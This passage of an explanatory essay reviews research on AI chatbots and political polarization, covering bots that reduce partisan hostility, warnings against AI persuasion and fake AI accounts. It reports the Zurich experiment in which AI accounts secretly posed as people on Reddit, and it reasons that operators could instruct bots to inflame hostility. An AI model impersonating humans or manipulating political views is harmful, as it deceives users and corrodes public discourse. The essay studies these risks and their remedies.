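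Repeating the conversations might make the reduction in hostility last, but no experiment has shown this. Suppose Dana talks to a bot every week, each conversation warms her by 9.75 degrees, and about a tenth of any extra warmth survives until the following week, as in the final study. Just before each new conversation, she would be only about 1.2 degrees warmer than if she had never started. Her feelings might change more if the bot kept telling her new things, or less if she got bored with it.

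### Using the same ability to raise hostility

None of these experiments instructed a bot to make people despise their opponents, but it is reasonable to infer that such a bot would work. A bot can reduce Dana's hostility if its picture of Republicans is more accurate than hers. An operator could instead tell it to play a Republican far worse than she imagines, and if she believed the portrayal, the same process should worsen her view of Republicans.

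Hruschka and Appel come closest to providing direct evidence. On a feeling thermometer, people who talked to the listening bot rated those who disagreed with them 0.23 standard deviations warmer than people who chatted about firefighters did, and 0.55 warmer than people who talked to the blunt bot did. By subtraction, the blunt bot left people about 0.3 standard deviations colder than the chat about firefighters did. A second measure, in which participants judged whether those who disagreed with them were selfish, mean or intelligent, implies no such harm. The researchers warn that unreceptive bots "could fuel polarization".

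The blunt bot also made people's opinions less extreme, by about as much as the listening bot did. A chatbot could therefore bring Carol's policy views closer to the Democrats' while lowering her opinion of people who disagree with her.

People might also be more willing to use a hostile bot than one that reduces hostility. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, people were most satisfied with the bot from their own party that agreed with them, and most willing to have similar discussions again. Its authors doubt that committed partisans would seek out the conversations that reduce hostility.

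The effect in this direction may also be smaller. In one study, Democrats who had only discussed pets rated Republicans at 17 degrees out of 100, so their ratings could not fall much further. Added hostility might also fade within a week, as added warmth did, unless a feed or another conversation renewed it.

### Warnings and accusations of bias

A short warning can make people harder for a chatbot to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Orchinik and Rand told some participants that a chatbot may have instructions to persuade or manipulate them and may present only one side. The chatbot then argued against most people's starting opinions, on housing in the first experiment and on one of 15 political questions in the second.

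The warnings cut the change in people's attitudes by about 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%). The general warning prevented about 2 points of movement on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and 3 in the second. Telling people which side the bot would argue for made no detectable difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general. However, the paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and the experiments measured attitudes straight after a conversation that followed the warning, so they don't show whether people would still be on their guard after seeing the same warning many times.

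*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment that used ChatGPT to try to correct economic misconceptions. Each of the 2,144 participants held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Before talking to ChatGPT, some read a message saying that its training data favoured the other party. The strongest version of this message added facts about Sam Altman's politics and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

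The strongest message made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive. Of the people who saw it, 22% completely gave up their mistaken belief, compared with 34% of those who saw no message. People who saw the strongest message also wrote more, argued back more, and were less willing afterwards to let an AI challenge their opinions.

A milder warning that AI systems can be biased despite their developers' efforts had no detectable effect in this experiment. Orchinik and Rand's general warning may have worked better because it mentioned deliberate persuasion, which gives people more reason to be suspicious than accidental bias does. This explanation is uncertain because the topics and models also differed between the experiments.

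Neither method distinguishes good arguments from bad ones. Orchinik and Rand have not tested whether their warning also weakens beneficial persuasion, but DiGiuseppe and Robison's results show that accusations of bias can weaken it. For example, a bot that gives 100 voters misleading information about AI and a bot that gives another 100 accurate information might each change ten minds. A warning that halves both effects would stop five people from being misled, but it would also stop five others from correcting a mistaken view.

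Either party can also use accusations of bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only true statements about Altman. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated to Democrats, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. An opponent of the AI testing bill could make this countermeasure part of their campaign by telling Carol what the Republicans read and Dana what the Democrats read, so that neither would believe a chatbot that accurately described the danger.

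### Fake accounts and hidden sponsors

A warning in a chat window doesn't help when an AI poses as a person elsewhere, such as a retired machinist in a Facebook group. Platforms look for accounts that post the same links within seconds of each other or log in from the same devices, but a swarm of AI accounts can avoid these patterns.

An experiment on Reddit gave some idea of how well a platform and its users detect such accounts. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a forum where people invite others to change their minds. One account claimed to be a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. Reddit said it had detected many of the accounts, but the others posted more than 1,700 comments, and the forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them.

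Stricter detection would catch more fake accounts but also wrongly flag more real ones. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, 10,000 of them fake, and its software catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags one real account in a thousand. The software would flag 9,000 fake accounts and about 100,000 real ones, so if the platform banned every flagged account, more than nine in ten of the bans would be mistakes.

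Proof of personhood is a credential showing that an account belongs to a real person, ideally without revealing who, which would remove the need to guess. If each person could get only one, an operator would need thousands of people to run thousands of verified accounts. World, a project co-founded by Altman, issues such credentials after scanning people's irises, but regulators in Spain and Kenya have ordered it to stop collecting the scans. People can also sell or lend their credentials, or use their own verified accounts to post text written by AI. The credential also wouldn't exclude the influencers who were paid to promote the AI industry's message, because they are real people.

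Poor verification can make matters worse. Twitter's blue tick once meant that the company had checked an account holder's identity. In November 2022 it began selling ticks, and an impostor with one posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. Three years later the European Commission fined the platform, by then called X, €120 million, partly because the ticks misled users.

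Labels and disclosure laws have patchy coverage. Most of the AI-made midterm ads carried no AI disclaimer, even in states with laws on such ads. Labels also don't stop messages from persuading people. Every message from Hruschka and Appel's bots carried the label "AI", and people still moderated their opinions.

Knowing who paid for the ad might matter more to Carol than knowing what software wrote it. But the Federal Election Commission has declined to make paid influencers tell their followers they were paid, and groups such as Build American AI don't have to name their donors. Journalists can sometimes trace a campaign, as Model Republic did, but usually only after the posts have spread. Platforms' reports on these operations mostly count removed accounts, which doesn't show whether the removals changed anyone's opinions.

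### A source on AI risk that both parties trust

The remedies for complacency are the least tested. If companies had to report accidents, and independent evaluators published what AI systems could do, voters would have better information than advertisements and politicians' remarks. California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office since January 2026. However, under the law the public sees only anonymised summaries, which may be too vague to change anyone's mind.

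Aviation offers one model for getting honest reports of mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report them to NASA, which removes their names, instead of to the regulator that could punish them. AI engineers might likewise be more willing to report near misses to a body that couldn't fine their employers. That would help experts find out what is going wrong, but the public would still need to believe the experts.

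No experiment seems to have tested whether incident reports or independent evaluations change what Democrats and Republicans believe about AI risk. The polls are not very encouraging, since voters' worry about AI barely changed even though METR and others published detailed reports on the attack on Hugging Face. Without the reports, however, that worry might have fallen.

Climate science shows that an authoritative source isn't enough to prevent partisan division. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, and their representatives approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, yet American voters still split by party over climate change. An organisation that evaluates AI would be open to the same attacks as ChatGPT, since an opponent would need only a photograph or a donation linking its director to one party. Appointing directors from both parties might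 help, but it could also make the organisation's reports too cautious to be useful.

Researchers could test this fairly cheaply. They could show several thousand people the same true account of an accident, attributing it at random to the company, an independent evaluator or a panel with members from both parties, then ask for their views on the danger and the testing bill, both immediately and a month later. All three bodies would need to have endorsed the account so that every attribution was true. The test should also include an evaluation that found a system safe, because a source that can only raise alarm isn't measuring the danger. People would be justified in worrying less after such an evaluation if it was sound.

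### From paid volunteers to the public

Many people were reluctant to have these conversations even when paid. Zhu and colleagues paid about $24 an hour, yet fewer than 10% of the people who qualified submitted a response. They discarded 27% of the complete submissions from the first session for poor quality, and about a third of the remaining participants didn't return for the second.

Lira Luttges and colleagues measured this reluctance by finding how long people would think about their own death to avoid a three-minute discussion of immigration with the other side. The average was 9.7 minutes if the partner was human and 5.1 if it was a bot. People were much less averse to the bot, but on average they still found talking to it worse than thinking about death for the same time. A minority with very strong feelings probably raised these averages, since most people in the later study chose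 to talk to a real opponent.

A voluntary service would struggle to reach enough people. If weekly conversations keep a person 1.2 degrees warmer, about half of all adults would have to take part every week to offset one year's growth in the gap between the parties (about 0.6 degrees). If 2% took part, the national average would change by about 0.02 degrees.

A company that runs a popular assistant could reach far more people without asking for volunteers. It could show a warning before political conversations, or have the assistant correct obvious caricatures of either party. But users may prefer an assistant that simply agrees with them, and politicians would accuse the company of bias whenever a correction went against their side. Changing what a feed promotes requires even less of users, and Stray and colleagues found that it led to a small reduction in hostility that was still present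 after months. The researchers could test this without the platforms' help because participants had agreed to take part, but the platforms would have to make the change to reach everyone else.
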